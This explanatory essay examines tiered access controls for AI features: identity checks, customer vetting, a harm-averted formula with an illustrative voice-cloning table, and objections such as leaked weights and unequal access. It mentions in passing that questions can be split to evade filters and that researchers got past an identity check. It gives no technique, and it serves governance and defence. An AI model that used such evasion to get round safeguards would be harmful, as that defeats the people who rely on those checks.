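A developer can restrict access to a whole model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or only to some of the answers a model gives. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes the second option for questions such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker could ask this in the same words, so a filter based only on wording can't distinguish between them.

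In Wybitul's example, basic biology stays open, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. These tiers would make it harder to split a forbidden question into innocent-looking ones, since some of those would need permission too.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes sorting whole systems by purpose. Systems for learning would have limited abilities by design, while more capable systems for research and business could require registration, identity checks and monitoring. A jailbreak can't extract an ability that a model lacks. Wybitul also considers separate models robust against attacks, but calls them impractical because a developer might have to maintain dozens.

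The developer must next decide whom to admit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends first writing a policy on which uses deserve access, then vetting customers much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic described a similar plan in October 2024, under which it would judge partners on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. For Daybreak, one of its security programmes, OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

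An identity document shows only who the applicant is. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a standard identity check at less than $2 per user. Judging whether someone has a good reason to write exploits takes much more work, and for the most sensitive uses a person probably has to do it.

Developers also have to decide what to record. Logs help them trace misuse, and in Wybitul's scheme the system could answer some borderline requests with extra logging instead of refusing them. But a log that links people's legal names to their questions is dangerous if it leaks, so Wybitul recommends analysing the records with tools that protect privacy.

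Finally, a developer needs rules for changing access, which are fairly simple for individual users. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a developer can cut off users who try to jailbreak a model, and that those users would have to pass the identity check again to return.

Deciding when to open a whole tier is harder. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests admitting more defenders as people fix existing flaws, but gives no numerical threshold. A developer could set a checkable rule, such as opening a feature to all subscribers if fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved users misuse it over three months, and closing it again if more than 1 in 100 do. These figures are only illustrative, and the developer would also have to define misuse and say how it looks for it.

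### A simple model of harm averted

A rough estimate of what a gate achieves multiplies four quantities:

harm averted = M × b × n × h

- M is the number of cases of misuse that would occur if everyone had access.
- b is the share of them that the gate blocks.
- n is the share of blocked users who find no equal substitute.
- h is the average harm per case.

Against this stands the benefit that legitimate users lose, which is the number of them kept out times what each loses.

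Suppose a company is deciding whether to put a gate on a voice-cloning feature. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Few substitutes | Many substitutes, useful mainly to criminals | Many substitutes, useful to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds a year with open access | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the gate blocks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of blocked users with no equal substitute | 60% | 10% | 10% |
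| Harm per fraud | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Harm averted** | **$960,000** | **$160,000** | **$160,000** |
| Legitimate users kept out | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Benefit each of them loses | $50 | $50 | $10 |
| **Benefits lost** | **$500,000** | **$500,000** | **$100,000** |
| **Net result** | **$460,000 gain** | **$340,000 loss** | **$60,000 gain** |

The gate is clearly worthwhile when blocked criminals have few substitutes, but it does more harm than good if most of them can go elsewhere. At a loss of $50 per legitimate user, it breaks even when about 31% of blocked users have no equal substitute.

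In the last column, legitimate users can also go elsewhere, so the gate has little effect on anyone. The cost of running it could then determine whether it is worth having. Checking 100,000 applicants at $2 each would cost $200,000 and turn the small gain into a loss.

The middle column may best describe voice cloning in 2024, when rival services accepted a customer's word about consent. A fraudster could easily lie to these services, while a hospital might not want to use one at all. Similarly, OpenAI kept deep research out of its API, but this achieved less because Perplexity offered a similar feature through its own API.

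Mythos Preview was closer to the first column, because no publicly available model was as good at writing exploits in April 2026. But it was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploitation, and other models keep improving, so access restrictions whose benefits clearly outweighed their drawbacks in April might prevent much less harm a year later.

The formula probably overstates somewhat how much harm gates prevent, because its factors are not independent. Solaiman and colleagues sorted GPT-2's potential misusers into people with few skills, people who could program moderately well, and well-resourced groups such as those backed by states. A gate mostly stops the first group, but the last could do far more damage per case, so the cases a gate prevents may be less harmful than average.

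On the other hand, a gate that requires people to give their names may deter some of them, and nobody can count the attempts they never make. For catastrophic risks, M, h and their product are little more than guesses.

A developer's usual safety tests mainly help estimate b. To estimate n, the developer has to test other companies' products, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it gave the tasks from Amazon's report to rival models. M and h depend on what criminals do outside the laboratory.

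### The case for tiers

A developer can test safeguards on a small group, where mistakes affect fewer people. It can also measure how much an access restriction inconveniences users. Wybitul used Anthropic's usage data to estimate that verification for biology would affect at most 0.85% of all queries, even if every question about pathogens required it. That seems a small burden for protection against a biological attack, although it would fall almost entirely on biologists.

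In cybersecurity, tiers also let defenders use a model before attackers can. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. The argument for giving defenders early access is strong because a flaw that has already been fixed is much less useful to an attacker who gets the same model later.

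The benefit of trusted access depends on people fixing the flaws it uncovers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends combining trusted access with quick decisions about which flaws matter most and an effective way to fix them. A head start that produces a long list of unpatched flaws could even help attackers if the list leaks.

This argument applies less well to other features. Banks can use the time to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, as OpenAI advised in 2024, but people can do little in advance to protect their faces from a video generator.

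Tiers also make it easier for a developer to act on a bad test result. Without them, it has to choose between releasing a dangerous ability and delaying the whole model. With tiers, Anthropic could release Fable 5 for ordinary work and limit exploit development to vetted users. A company is probably more willing to act on a result if it has to hold back only part of a launch.

Wybitul also argues that legitimate users lose nothing if the developer offers verification only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, since they can still accept the refusal or can now prove who they are. This is convincing as long as the developer doesn't start refusing more requests. A developer has less reason to keep its filters narrow if it can tell professionals who complain to apply for access.

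### Objections and replies

A high price keeps the first group of users small, but it is nearly useless for judging their intentions. The criminals who used a cloned voice to take $240,000 from a British energy company could have used that money to pay for a $200-a-month subscription for a hundred years. A payment card can help investigators trace a user, but criminals also use stolen cards.

Gated access can also spread beyond approved users. Solaiman points out that they can share their passwords or screens, or pass on a downloaded model. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a version on its own servers, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier.

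Developers can prevent some unauthorized use of restricted tiers. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber have had to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes a stolen password much less useful, but a member can still run a request for a friend.

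There is little evidence on how well identity checks work. Researchers at Reality Defender got past Sora's check within a day, and Consumer Reports easily cloned a voice on most of the services it tested. Those checks concerned a person's likeness or consent, so the results are weak evidence about programmes that require a government ID. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published how often impostors pass their vetting, and Wybitul gives a cost for identity checks but no success rate. Even a perfect identity check would admit people who use their real ID and intend to cause harm.

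Small pilots often miss rare harms. If a problem affects 1 user in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in a 1,000-person pilot will encounter it, while a release to 100,000 people would produce about ten cases. The best approach is to widen access in steps and wait long enough at each one to see what goes wrong.

Choosing varied users also helps. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. This would improve on the usual arrangement, in which the developer picks the people who judge its product.

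There is more evidence for the objection that restricted access favors large firms. Project Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology companies, while federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved, according to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. Jaya Baloo, an executive at Aisle, argued in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are already frequent targets and often can't afford even basic security products.

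IAPS notes that because so many people use the large firms' products, fixing a flaw in one of them protects even customers who have never heard of Glasswing. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit a wider group of thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, compared with about 40 organizations for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

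Neither point helps a water utility with a badly configured server and nobody to fix it. The utility may need a technician more than a login. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that access depends on whether a system is available, and also on people's resources, how easy the system is to use and whether it meets their needs.

Some critics worry more broadly that tiers give AI companies too much power over who can use important technology. Shevlane replies that open release gives people the freedom to use a tool but no say in how others use it. It may also help powerful people most, since an employee, for example, can't realistically use surveillance software on their boss. Open release therefore wouldn't necessarily spread power more evenly, but that doesn't justify leaving decisions about access to the companies. Shevlane wants governments or independent bodies to set the rules.

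The last objection is that a visible restriction can make a launch look more cautious than it was. If OpenAI had kept deep research out of the API because of persuasion risks, the restriction would have achieved little while o3-mini was available through the API. Companies can reasonably answer that a restriction may prevent harm even if it also improves their image. Outsiders can judge this better by looking at how many misusers the restriction stops and what else those people could use, rather than at the announcement.

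### Why safety policies rarely cover single features

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that link dangerous abilities to safeguards, but the main thresholds in the current versions apply to models rather than product features.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's current framework is still the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But on 1 September, OpenAI used the framework to designate Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

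OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold by what the whole model can do. The resulting safeguards limited who could use Astra's hacking abilities, so in this case a threshold for a model led indirectly to a feature restriction.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, also describes whole AI systems, such as one that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Its safeguards include access tiers, in which trusted users can be exempt from the classifiers that block such help. Anthropic addresses less catastrophic harms through its usage policy and other work. Even for catastrophic risks, it says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

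Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" below its existing "critical capability levels" for severe risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new levels require assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical. The change requires action earlier, but the levels still measure a model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of 12 companies, likewise describes their thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk.

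The main reason is probably that these policies cover much more severe harms than a cloned voice or a deepfake usually causes. Features also change much faster than policies. OpenAI opened, renamed or closed several Sora features within 18 months, and the risk of each depended on its filters and default settings as well as the model. Some decisions, such as whether blind people should be able to learn who is in a photograph, can't be reduced to a score. A company may also be reluctant to publish a number that could later stop it from selling a popular feature.

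Companies can set thresholds for individual features. Before OpenAI opened access to GPT-4's image input in 2023, it set one for forbidden requests in screenshots. A company could set similar targets for consent checks or likeness filters and publish them before testing begins.
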